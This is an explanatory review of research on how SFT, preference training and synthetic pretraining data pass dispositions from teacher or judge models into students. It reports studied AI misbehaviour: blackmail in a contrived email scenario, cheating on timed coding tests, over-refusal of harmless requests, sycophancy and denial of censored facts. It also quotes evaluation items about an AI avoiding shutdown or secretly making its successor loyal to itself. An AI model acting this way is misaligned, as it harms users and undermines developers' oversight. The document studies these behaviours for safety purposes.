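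Most shifts of this size did not change what the student said, so a student could become slightly more inclined towards an animal without naming it noticeably more often. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve designs and detected a change in the choice of animal in only two, each by less than one percentage point. Neither change remained significant after they corrected for the number of designs tested.

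The word "preference" may also be too strong. Judges told to love an animal tended to favour invented words that shared letters with its name, or numbers of a particular size. Telling a judge to hate the animal left much of the pattern in its number scores unchanged, so the effect came largely from having the animal's name in the instruction. The researchers repeated six designs with different instructions. Transfer occurred in five when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate the animal, and in two when the instruction only mentioned reading about the animal.

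The researchers then replaced the animals with dispositions that a developer might care about, such as rudeness and harshness. After 80 steps, six of twelve designs showed a reliable shift, four towards the judge's disposition and two away from it. Choices calculated from the students' answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point. These results show that a judge can influence a student in ways that nobody could detect by reading the training data. The experiment did not test for lock-in, because the researchers did not go on to train the students on human comparisons that contradicted the judge.

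The match between judge and student mattered a lot. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any design when Qwen judged Llama or Llama judged Qwen. They also found none in the 16 combinations they trained with larger judges, although some of those judges came from the student's own family. The other judges still had detectable animal-related preferences, but they favoured different lists, and rewarding those lists did not push the student's preferences in the same direction. The experiments could have missed a weaker effect.

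Choosing a judge from another family may therefore reduce this hidden influence, and it also reduces the risk of preference leakage if the judge is unrelated to the teacher. It does not remove biases that are visible in the judge's scores. For example, a judge that gives long answers higher scores can reinforce them in any student that sometimes writes them.

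## Self-Instruct data and the preference training that follows it

A language model can also influence an assistant before any judge compares answers, by writing the examples that the assistant imitates during SFT. Self-Instruct, a widely copied recipe, generates such examples from a small set written by people. It uses no reward, but it shapes the model that preference optimization starts from. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference optimization then changes the opinions set by SFT. Ordinary preference data mostly left those opinions in place. Pairs of opposed answers could overturn them, depending on the training algorithm and the SFT data.

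### From 175 tasks to 52,000

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach the original GPT-3 to follow instructions with almost no human examples. This OpenAI base model tended to answer an instruction with irrelevant or repetitive text. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks as the first task pool, each with an instruction and one worked example.

In each round, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 writes similar new ones. For each new instruction, GPT-3 then writes an input, if one is needed, and an answer. A program filters the results and adds the instructions that pass to the pool, where later rounds can draw on them.

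Classification tasks have only a few possible answers, and when GPT-3 wrote the input first, its inputs tended to fit just one of them. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences. Its prior had skewed the data even though nobody had asked it for a preference. Wang and colleagues therefore had it generate the answer first for these tasks and then write an input to match.

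Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the whole set, and its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, which had learned from human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 seems to have learned the form of a response even from flawed answers. Training on better answers, all rewritten by a later InstructGPT model, produced a model that did 10% better in human ratings.

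### What the seeds and filters control

Six of the eight examples in every prompt are seed tasks written by people, so the seeds influence the subjects and format of new tasks throughout the process. GPT-3's weights stay fixed during generation, so a bias cannot compound through retraining as it can in self-rewarding models. It can still build up a little through the two model-generated examples in each prompt.

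The main filter removes near-duplicates. It rejects a new instruction if its ROUGE-L score against any instruction in the pool is 0.7 or more. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Suppose the pool contains "Write an argument for stricter immigration rules", and GPT-3 proposes the same sentence with "against" in place of "for". Six of the seven words match, which gives a score of 0.86, so the filter discards the second instruction. Although the filter is meant to increase variety, it can therefore leave the data with only one side of an argument.

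Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions that are too long or too short, and answers that merely repeat the input. If GPT-3 gives different answers to the same input, the program also drops those examples. None of these rules checks whether an answer is correct or which opinion it expresses. Wang and colleagues warn that the process could amplify social biases, such as stereotypes about gender or race.

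### Alpaca and its teacher

Self-Instruct fine-tunes GPT-3 on data that GPT-3 itself generated. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used one model to generate the data and another to learn from it. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model already tuned to follow instructions, wrote 52,000 instructions and answers from the same 175 seeds, for less than $500. Taori and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta, on this data for less than $100.

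In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred the student, Alpaca, 90 times and its teacher, text-davinci-003, 89 times. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attribute to the teacher's brevity. A developer who uses this method therefore adds the teacher's habits to the priors already in the student's weights. Neither project measured whether opinions carried over along with style.

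### Measuring opinions during training

Bhatia and colleagues started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people from 75 countries. They had GPT-4o reword the prompts as questions, then drew 50 questions on each of eleven contested topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One of the 550 questions is "Do you think we should close the gates and stop immigration?"

At regular checkpoints during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Stance here means stance towards the topic, so answering "no" to the question about closing the gates counts as support for immigration. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers, and GPT-4o's labels were also consistent with the researchers'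 own judgement on a sample of 100.

The labels are coarse and treat economic and cultural opposition to immigration as the same stance. The results on racism are especially hard to interpret. Training on Alpaca appeared to increase support for it by 6 to 13 percentage points, but GPT-4o may have counted some answers that merely acknowledged racism as support.

### Early shifts during SFT

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on either the Alpaca data or WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5. Models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the experiment cannot show how opinions learned from human answers would differ.

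The researchers estimated the opinions in each dataset by searching it for material similar to the 550 questions. In WildChat, 72.3% of the matches were neutral, and 62% of the neutral answers they sampled read like refusals. In Alpaca, 67% of the matches were supportive.

The students moved towards these profiles. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 73 percentage points on abortion and 38 on immigration. Training on Alpaca raised its probability of a supportive answer by 15 points on both topics but lowered support for the death penalty by 7. When asked about stopping immigration, the smaller Qwen model trained on WildChat said it had no personal opinion and then presented both sides. The version trained on Alpaca rejected the idea and praised the diversity immigrants bring.

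With WildChat, nearly all of the change came before the first saved checkpoint, about 9% of the way through training. By then, a model had trained on about 64,000 conversations, most of them presumably about other subjects. With Alpaca, changes were also often complete by the first checkpoint, after about 12,800 examples, but some took almost half the run. SFT also sets most of the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, so its influence extends beyond small open models.

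The two datasets differ in size, prompts and teacher, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Perhaps text-davinci-003 would have been just as neutral as GPT-3.5 if it had answered WildChat's users. Having both teachers answer the same prompts would show how much of the difference in neutrality comes from the teacher.

### Why ordinary preference data changed little

The researchers next trained the SFT models on 60,908 preference pairs from UltraFeedback or the same number from Anthropic's human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared PPO, DPO and simple preference optimization (SimPO). SimPO trains directly on pairs, as DPO does, but does not compare the model with its starting version. It minimizes

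−log sigmoid(β × (average log probability of the chosen response − average log probability of the rejected response) − γ)

where each average is per token and γ is a margin by which the chosen response should win.

The table shows the percentage-point changes in the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer from SFT on WildChat and from the preference optimization on UltraFeedback that followed.

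| Topic | SFT | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +73 | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | +38 | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | +25 | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these later changes minimal. That is fair for abortion, but on climate change SimPO removed almost all of the neutrality SFT had added. Results on abortion were similarly stable with the Anthropic data.

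Their explanation is that the pairs have a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses express nearly the same mix of stances. Many pairs differ only in style or tone. Suppose 60% of the chosen responses and 60% of the rejected ones are supportive, and the rest are neutral. Then supportive responses beat neutral ones exactly as often as they lose to them, and a Bradley-Terry model that learns only from the stances will give the two stances equal scores.

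Under the KL-penalized objective, supportive and neutral responses that earn the same reward stay in the proportions that SFT gave them. A reward that does not distinguish between stances on immigration therefore preserves the assistant's existing stance instead of pulling it towards an even balance of opinions. SimPO's loss has no term that ties the model to its starting version, which may be why SimPO moved the model further than the others did on two of the three topics.

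Like the earlier comparisons between equally blunt answers, the later data barely contradicted what the model had learned, so this persistence is not lock-in.

### Pairs that disagree

To supply the missing contrast, Bhatia and colleagues collected 9,453 prompts on the eleven topics from the two preference datasets. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote two answers to each, one supporting a stated position and one opposing it. The researchers always labeled the supporting answer as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. Each topic had about 860 prompts on average, far fewer than the 60,908 pairs in each ordinary dataset.

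The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the probability of the stance the labels favoured, averaged over the eleven topics. The paper's appendix gives the results for each topic.

| Model after SFT | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| Llama 3B, WildChat | Opposition | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 4B, WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
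| Qwen 4B, WildChat | Opposition | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Alpaca | Opposition | +36 | +27 | +2 |

The appendix lists identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca. This is probably a copying error, so the last two rows should count as evidence about one model at most.

For models trained on WildChat, DPO produced large shifts in stance and PPO produced almost none. On abortion, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 84 points with one set of labels and its opposition by 90 points with the other. The model's scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests changed little, so the new stances did not come from a broad loss of ability.

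When the labels favoured opposition to immigration, DPO raised opposition by 46 points and lowered support by 6, according to the appendix. The main text mistakenly reports the 46-point rise as a rise in support. It also says that DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, without making it the dominant stance. However, opposition rose by more than 50 points on five of the eleven topics, so it must have become the most common stance on those.

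Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO mainly amplifies stances that SFT has already made common. A given change in the odds has less visible effect on a rare stance, as in the earlier example of the rarely blunt assistant. The Qwen model trained on WildChat fits their account, since it moved further towards support than towards opposition, but the Llama model moved slightly further towards opposition.

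SimPO increased support in the WildChat models but rarely increased opposition. When the labels favoured opposition, it mostly turned supportive answers into neutral ones. On gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, for instance, the Qwen model's support fell by 23 points and its neutrality rose by the same amount.

### Why the algorithms differed

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, and the stance did move further when they weakened the penalty. But the penalty was already weak in their main setting, β = 0.05. At the exact solution, a score advantage of 1 would multiply a response's odds by e^20, or almost 500 million. The assistant must have ended training well short of that solution, so the penalty cannot fully explain the small effect.

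PPO can reinforce an opposing answer only if the assistant produces one, whereas DPO and SimPO train on answers that another model has already written. This may explain why PPO worked better after SFT on Alpaca than after SFT on WildChat. Alpaca left the smaller Llama model 5 to 35 points more likely to give opposing answers, depending on the topic, so PPO had more of them to reinforce. PPO's reward model also learned from pairs of supporting and opposing answers, which gave it little direct evidence about how to score the neutral answers that WildChat had made common.

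The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may be a simpler explanation for why DPO moved opinions most. Bhatia and colleagues used a rate 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO, with the same batch size and number of passes through the data. They followed published recommendations for each method, so the results show what developers might get from common recipes, but not whether DPO would still move opinions most at equal learning rates. The low rate may also explain SimPO's modest shifts better than its margin γ does, since changing γ had little effect.

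The paper's account of β in DPO is also doubtful. It reports that a smaller β reduced the change in stance by keeping the model closer to the SFT model, but its own formula implies that a smaller β allows more movement, just as a weaker KL penalty does. In DPO, the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses is β times the change in their log odds since SFT. To predict a 73% preference, that gap must equal 1, so the log odds must change by 10 when β is 0.1 but by only 2 when β is 0.5. A short run might still show the reported pattern, because each pair's initial push on the log odds is proportional to β. In that case the model would have moved less because it had not finished training.

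### What a correction needs

If a developer starts with Self-Instruct data and wants people's preferences to correct an opinion in it, they need comparisons between that opinion and an alternative. They can check for these before training by measuring the value gap. This involves classifying the stance of each chosen and rejected response, then counting how often the two differ and which stance people prefer. If few pairs differ in stance, or people choose each stance equally often, even a large dataset will probably leave the opinion as it was after SFT.

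The algorithm also has to be able to change the assistant's behavior. With PPO, the developer needs to check that the assistant sometimes produces the desired answer. If it almost never does, the developer could first train it on written examples, through SFT or DPO. A higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty may also help, but either could cause unwanted changes elsewhere.

Human corrections would usually be weaker than those in the experiment, where every label on a topic favoured the same side and a model had written each answer to take a clear position. People disagree about abortion and immigration, so their labels would be mixed and would imply a smaller score gap. The experiment shows that later data can overturn an opinion learned from a machine, but it provides little evidence of how many human judgements a more balanced correction would take.

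DPO's success is evidence against lock-in in the WildChat models, because fewer than 10,000 pairs shifted them away from neutrality on several topics. PPO started from the same models and used the same pairs, so a lack of contrast in the data cannot explain why it failed to shift them. But Bhatia and colleagues measured the assistants' answers and did not report how PPO's separate reward models scored each stance. Those reward models may have learned the new preference while the assistants kept answering as before. Using each reward model to score supportive, neutral and opposing answers to the 550 questions would show whether it had learned the preference.

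## Traits Gemini inherits from the model that wrote its training answers

Bhatia and colleagues found that small open models got most of their opinions from SFT, and that ordinary preference data changed those opinions little. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Gemini, Google's main family of language models. In a second study, the team linked two of Gemini's more unusual behaviours to the model that writes the SFT answers. Deleting the most relevant examples did not remove these behaviours. The team published both studies in June 2026 as informal research updates rather than papers.

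Both updates are about assistants, and neither tests a reward model. They are still relevant to learned rewards because the SFT model often writes the responses that judges compare. If nearly all of those responses share a habit, it has little effect on which ones the judges prefer.

### Gemini without reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data. It compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

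Some tests posed a dilemma in a single prompt, and a judge recorded how often the models made the wrong choice and how often they seemed to realize they were being tested. Others measured how often the models refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a coding test, the models had to speed up an algorithm that was timed by a script they could not edit, and the judge looked for cheating. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and had judges look for unwanted behaviour, although many of the cases they flagged are probably false alarms.

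The SFT-only models and the production models scored about the same across the tests. Google DeepMind concludes that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety properties, which the team had not expected. It cautions that the claim may not hold for other model families or for future versions of Gemini.

The comparison cannot separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, because every model went through both. It shows only that reinforcement learning changed these behaviours little in Gemini, and a different version of that training might change them more. A commenter on the update suggested that Google's safety training during reinforcement learning may be weak, or that the dilemmas may not test the behaviours it changes.

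### One set of prompts, several teachers

A developer who finds an unwanted habit in a model after SFT might delete the training examples that show it and train again. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that this often works surprisingly badly. It investigates why by studying three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT and that Olmo 3 lacks at the same stage.

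The first trait is date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026. The team measured how often this happened on 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. The team tested for blackmail in a scenario it calls highly contrived, in which the model handles a company's email and finds evidence of an affair that it could use as leverage. To measure negative emotion, the team repeatedly told the model it was wrong, and a judge rated the intensity of its distress from 0 to 10.

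The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and collected four sets of answers to them. One set came from Olmo's training data and was written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set and measured the three traits. The fine-tuned models shared starting weights and prompts, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the answers. The comparison of WildChat with Alpaca lacked this control.

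Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when Olmo did. The scores of students trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers also broadly rose and fell with their teachers' scores. However, the students doubted the date less often and blackmailed more often than their teachers did.

The student trained on Olmo's answers was the least likely to use an opportunity for blackmail when it noticed one. It also noticed slightly less often, but that alone doesn't explain the drop in blackmail.

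Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's SFT data to the Olmo prompts, and it stayed about the same whichever teacher answered them. Gemini's own prompts may leave open how to respond to repeated criticism, or they may lead the teacher to write frustrated answers. The team did not test which explanation is right. Pretraining also seems to matter, because Olmo showed less negative emotion than Gemini 3 Flash after training on Olmo data.

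### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The team next mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's. When it chose the prompts for each model at random, date confusion rose in proportion to the share of Gemini answers. Blackmail rose faster, so a smaller share was enough to produce it, though those results were noisier.

The team then chose prompts by content. A judge found 734 prompts where at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, and 540 where at least one involved role-play. The team trained four models for each group. The table shows date confusion results for the date prompts and blackmail results for the role-play prompts.

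| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | Absent |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present |

Replacing Gemini's answers on 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Deletion takes away the clearest examples of the habit, but the student must still respond somehow to a document from 2026, and the remaining Gemini answers influence how it does so. Replacement answers give the student examples of what to do instead.

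More kinds of answer could produce blackmail than date confusion. Almost every group of prompts that the team tried affected blackmail, but only the date prompts affected date confusion more than their number would predict. Blackmail increased even in a run that used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, all of which Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer, and Olmo's answers for the rest. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and that students learn this broader tendency.

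### Why deletion might fail

Deleting flagged answers may leave mild examples behind. A judge might flag an answer that openly doubts the date but miss one that calls a 2026 report hypothetical, and a model trained on enough of the missed answers could learn the habit. The team's results are compatible with this explanation.

Another possibility is that SFT moves the student towards whichever persona would plausibly have written all of the training answers, and the student then acquires that persona's other traits too. A simple calculation shows why deleting the date prompts would then do so little. Suppose the student starts with equal odds on two personas, one that doubts the date in a tenth of its answers to date prompts and one that never does. Suppose also that each of the 9,266 answers to other prompts is 0.1% more likely under the doubting persona. Together, those answers favour the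 doubting persona by about 10,500 to 1, even with all 734 date prompts deleted. But each replacement answer that accepts the date multiplies those odds by 0.9, so 88 of them are enough to bring the odds back to even.

The team treats the smooth rise of date confusion in the random mixtures as mild evidence for a persona. This evidence is very weak, because a steady accumulation of mild examples would also produce a smooth rise. The differences between the traits count against the simplest persona explanation, in which the student learns a single quality of being like Gemini, because all three traits should then have followed the teacher.

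The results are clearer about pretraining lock-in, the idea that pretraining fixes a trait so firmly that the assistant will have it whatever SFT data is used. Lock-in doesn't explain date confusion or blackmail, because both largely disappeared when the same pretrained model learned from other teachers' answers. Pretraining may still contribute to negative emotion.

Gemini's SFT prompts cannot be the whole cause of date confusion or blackmail either, since both traits appeared on prompts from Olmo's data. Subliminal learning is also an unlikely cause. According to Anthropic, it occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights.

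### The same contrast in open models

The best evidence that the contrast extends beyond Gemini comes from *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026). Conmy had Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model that blackmails almost every time in a version of the same test, answer 20,000 prompts drawn to match Olmo's SFT data. Fine-tuning Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on these answers raised its blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%. When Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmails about 2% of the time, answered those 844 prompts instead, the rate was only 8.7%, so replacing 4% of the answers removed about four fifths of the increase.

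The transfer depended on the student model. Blackmail did not pass to a pretrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model or to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which was probably too small to follow the scenario coherently.

Conmy's results on negative emotion differ from the Gemini team's. A Qwen student that learned from Gemma 3 expressed more distress than one that learned from Llama, so the teacher mattered here. The effect was small, with distress averaging 0.68 out of 10 after Conmy deleted 1,011 answers that a judge had flagged for any negative emotion. Deleting 1,988 answers by combining several judging passes lowered the average only to 0.63. Most of the additional deletions were borderline, which suggests that finding more mild examples would not reduce distress much further.

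Conmy also tested whether the Qwen student expressed distress because it identified as Gemma and was imitating descriptions of Gemma from its pretraining data. Deleting every training answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it still expressed just as much distress. This rules out one form of the persona explanation, though the student could still have inferred a distressed persona without attaching a name to it.

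A third experiment concerned censorship. Qwen3.5-9B denies about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on topics such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. A small Llama model denied about 1% of them before training on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 general prompts, and more than 30% afterward. A classifier flagged only four of those answers as sensitive, and deleting them left the rate at about 35%. Conmy then added 660 prompts about China to the original set. The Llama model denied 48% of the facts when trained with Qwen's answers to these prompts, and about 5% when trained with Gemma 3's more honest answers.

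The added prompts made up about 3% of the data, yet they outweighed whatever the student had absorbed from the rest. This is strong evidence that the trait was not permanent, although Conmy mixed the honest answers into the same training run rather than adding them afterwards. Another model wrote those answers, so the experiment does not test whether people could correct the trait.

Both replacement and addition require a developer to know which prompts matter. The choice was obvious for censorship, but few people would have guessed that role-play affects blackmail. Conmy reports that the Gemini team found the connection only after testing parts of Olmo's data separately and noticing that one part with a lot of role-play had a large effect.

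### The announced follow-up

The Gemini team had said that more work on failed filtering was coming from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Rosser and Lee (2026), supervised by two members of the team, published it by early July as *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They studied seven behaviours that Olmo 3 7B shows after SFT, including a tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid, a liberal political lean and refusal of harmful requests.

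Rosser and Lee used several methods to score about 25,000 SFT examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour. They deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared it with a model retrained after deleting the same number of random examples. For most behaviours, targeted deletion reduced the behaviour no more than random deletion did. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but deleting the top 10% did not make such phrases less common in the model's responses. The main exception was refusal, which targeted deletion did reduce.

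The methods could find bad data in an easier case. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, a kind of data that makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. When a model was trained on the full mix, 18.7% of its answers were misaligned. A judge model then picked 6,000 examples to delete, 5,837 of them financial, and the rate fell to zero. So deletion can work when a distinct group of examples teaches the behaviour and the rest of the data does not.

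For the broader behaviours, Rosser and Lee suspect that SFT brings out an assistant persona that the model already has. Before SFT, Olmo 3 is "mid-trained" on 100 billion tokens, including instructions, answers and reasoning. When they fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, it still developed a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides. Their explanation is also supported by some deletions they repeated on a version that had skipped mid-training, where filtering worked somewhat better. The Gemini results fit it less well, because there the choice of teacher determined whether two of the traits appeared.

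One of their results also counts against replacement as a general remedy. After they removed every bold marker from the training answers and retrained the model, it used bold just as often. If this holds up, it would be closer to lock-in than anything in the Gemini work, because the new answers directly contradicted the habit. But it is a single result from a short training run, and apart from the missing markers, the answers were still as the original teacher wrote them.

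Deleting suspect examples can also fail in preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 60,000 such examples from a DPO dataset did not reduce a model's tendency to agree with users. The same method had earlier reduced a different behaviour by 63% by removing 30,000 examples. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) likewise warns that removing harmful actions from training data in which a model acts as an agent can fail to remove a disposition of the model that generated the data.

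### Preference training after an inherited trait

The Gemini team and Conmy changed the SFT data before training. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether preference optimization could correct an inherited trait afterwards. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when it served a business goal, and another to avoid that risk. Both copies and the original model then answered the same science and technical questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers.

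Students from other model families still moved towards their teacher's disposition, but the effect was weaker and less consistent when the teachers were Mistral models. Granite 4.1 8B, an IBM model, avoided harm in 51.5% of test scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The difference remained when a third model paraphrased the teachers' answers.

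Tang and Yen then trained some of the students with DPO, using either general safety comparisons or comparisons about the trade-off between harm and business goals. The table shows how often each student avoided harm.

| Student | Teacher | Before DPO | General DPO | Targeted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
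| Granite 4.1 8B | Original | 44.7% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

DPO made every student more cautious, but the students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than the others. The KL-penalized objective would multiply the odds of avoiding harm by the same factor for students of either teacher, so the remaining gap need not mean that DPO had less effect on the harm-accepting teacher's students. The Qwen results fit this closely, since targeted DPO multiplied the odds by about 1.4 for both students. The gap narrowed for Granite, where the odds rose by a factor of about 2.1 for the original teacher's student and 3.1 for the harm-accepting teacher's student.

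A developer can change the SFT data instead of strengthening the preference training. When Tang and Yen replaced answers from the harm-accepting teacher with answers from the original model, the student avoided harm more often, and its accuracy on unseen questions did not change significantly.

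## Synthetic documents added early or late in pretraining

A developer can also add synthetic documents to the pretraining text, before SFT. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. Models trained on the good examples chose harmful options much less often, and most of the difference remained after SFT and DPO. Adding the documents only at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

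A disposition formed in pretraining could carry into a learned reward, as the leanings of Llama and Gemma did. But Tice and colleagues tested assistants and did not train a separate reward model. Their study addresses whether early synthetic data leaves a lasting prior, but it did not test whether human comparisons would remove that prior from a reward.

### Documents about AI systems

Science fiction and safety research on the web describe many AI systems that deceive people or turn on them. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model told it is an AI will predict the behaviour these texts describe. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

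Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions used to measure misalignment, basing them on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. One is misaligned but would help an AI pursue a goal such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one example, an AI designing its own successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Of the questions, 2,671 are based on articles and podcasts, and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

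Six language models then wrote documents to match the article questions. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the good choice and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents take the form of news stories, research papers, lectures or film plots, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative. Tice and colleagues generated no documents for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training data.

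The models have 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better material in a stage called midtraining. The baseline model had nothing added. For two others, good or bad documents made up about 1% of the data in both stages, or 5.5 billion tokens in all. A keyword filter removed most text about AI from the fourth model's data.

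### Rates before and after post-training

The baseline model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions. Adding good documents lowered the rate to 9%, and adding bad documents raised it to 51%. Removing text about AI lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, so adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than removing bad ones did.

On the textbook questions, good documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. Bad documents left it at 40%, so their small effect on the article questions did not extend to new scenarios.

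Chance on these two-option questions is 50%. The baseline model was the most inclined to pick an answer by its position, and Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, which pushes such a model's score towards 50%. The baseline's 45% may therefore partly reflect answers chosen by position rather than content, and some of the fall to 9% may come from the model learning to answer based on content.

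All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, following the Olmo 3 recipe. SFT used 2.15 million conversations and DPO about 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", the baseline assistant chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the assistant trained on good documents chose it 9% of the time. Without the instruction, the figures were 35% and 13%.

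So the good-document model's low rate did not come from post-training, which raised the rate a little without the instruction, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute such increases to a mismatch in subject. Their documents concern deception and power-seeking, whereas the safety examples in Olmo 3's data mostly concern users asking for dangerous or toxic material.

That mismatch also limits what we can conclude about lock-in from the result. Hardly any of the later data contradicted the documents, so the prior may have lasted because little opposed it. Bhatia and colleagues similarly found that ordinary preference pairs left a model's opinions in place. The DPO stage may also have changed the model little. Tice and colleagues list a β of 5, which keeps the model close to its starting point under the standard formula, though a version of the loss that averages over tokens would allow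 more movement. The preferences also didn't come mainly from people, since Olmo 3's recipe marks a larger model's responses as preferred over a smaller one's.

### Early against late

To find out when the documents matter most, Tice and colleagues trained more models. Some received the documents only in midtraining, the last 9% of base training, and others only in an extra billion tokens after base training. Both kinds of model saw about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, roughly a tenth as much as the models that received it throughout. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions.

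| Documents | When added | Base model | After SFT and DPO | With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Good | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good | Final billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Bad | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Bad | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
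| Bad | Final billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

In the base models, documents added near the end of training moved the rate furthest in both directions, to 0.9% with good examples and 73.5% with bad ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a network were shaped mainly by what it saw first. After post-training, the rate with good documents in the final billion tokens was still within two percentage points of the rate with good documents added throughout, and with the prompt the two were practically equal.

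A prior can persist even when the documents that instill it come late in pretraining. The effect of the latest documents was still large after SFT, which used about four billion tokens, eight times as many as the synthetic text. A developer can therefore give a finished base model a new disposition with a modest amount of further training, and an unwanted disposition may not date from the start of pretraining.

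However, this comparison confounds timing with concentration, because synthetic text made up half of the final billion tokens but only about 1% of midtraining. The higher concentration could explain why the effect of the latest documents lasted better than that of the same quantity spread over midtraining, which left the assistant at 24.2%.

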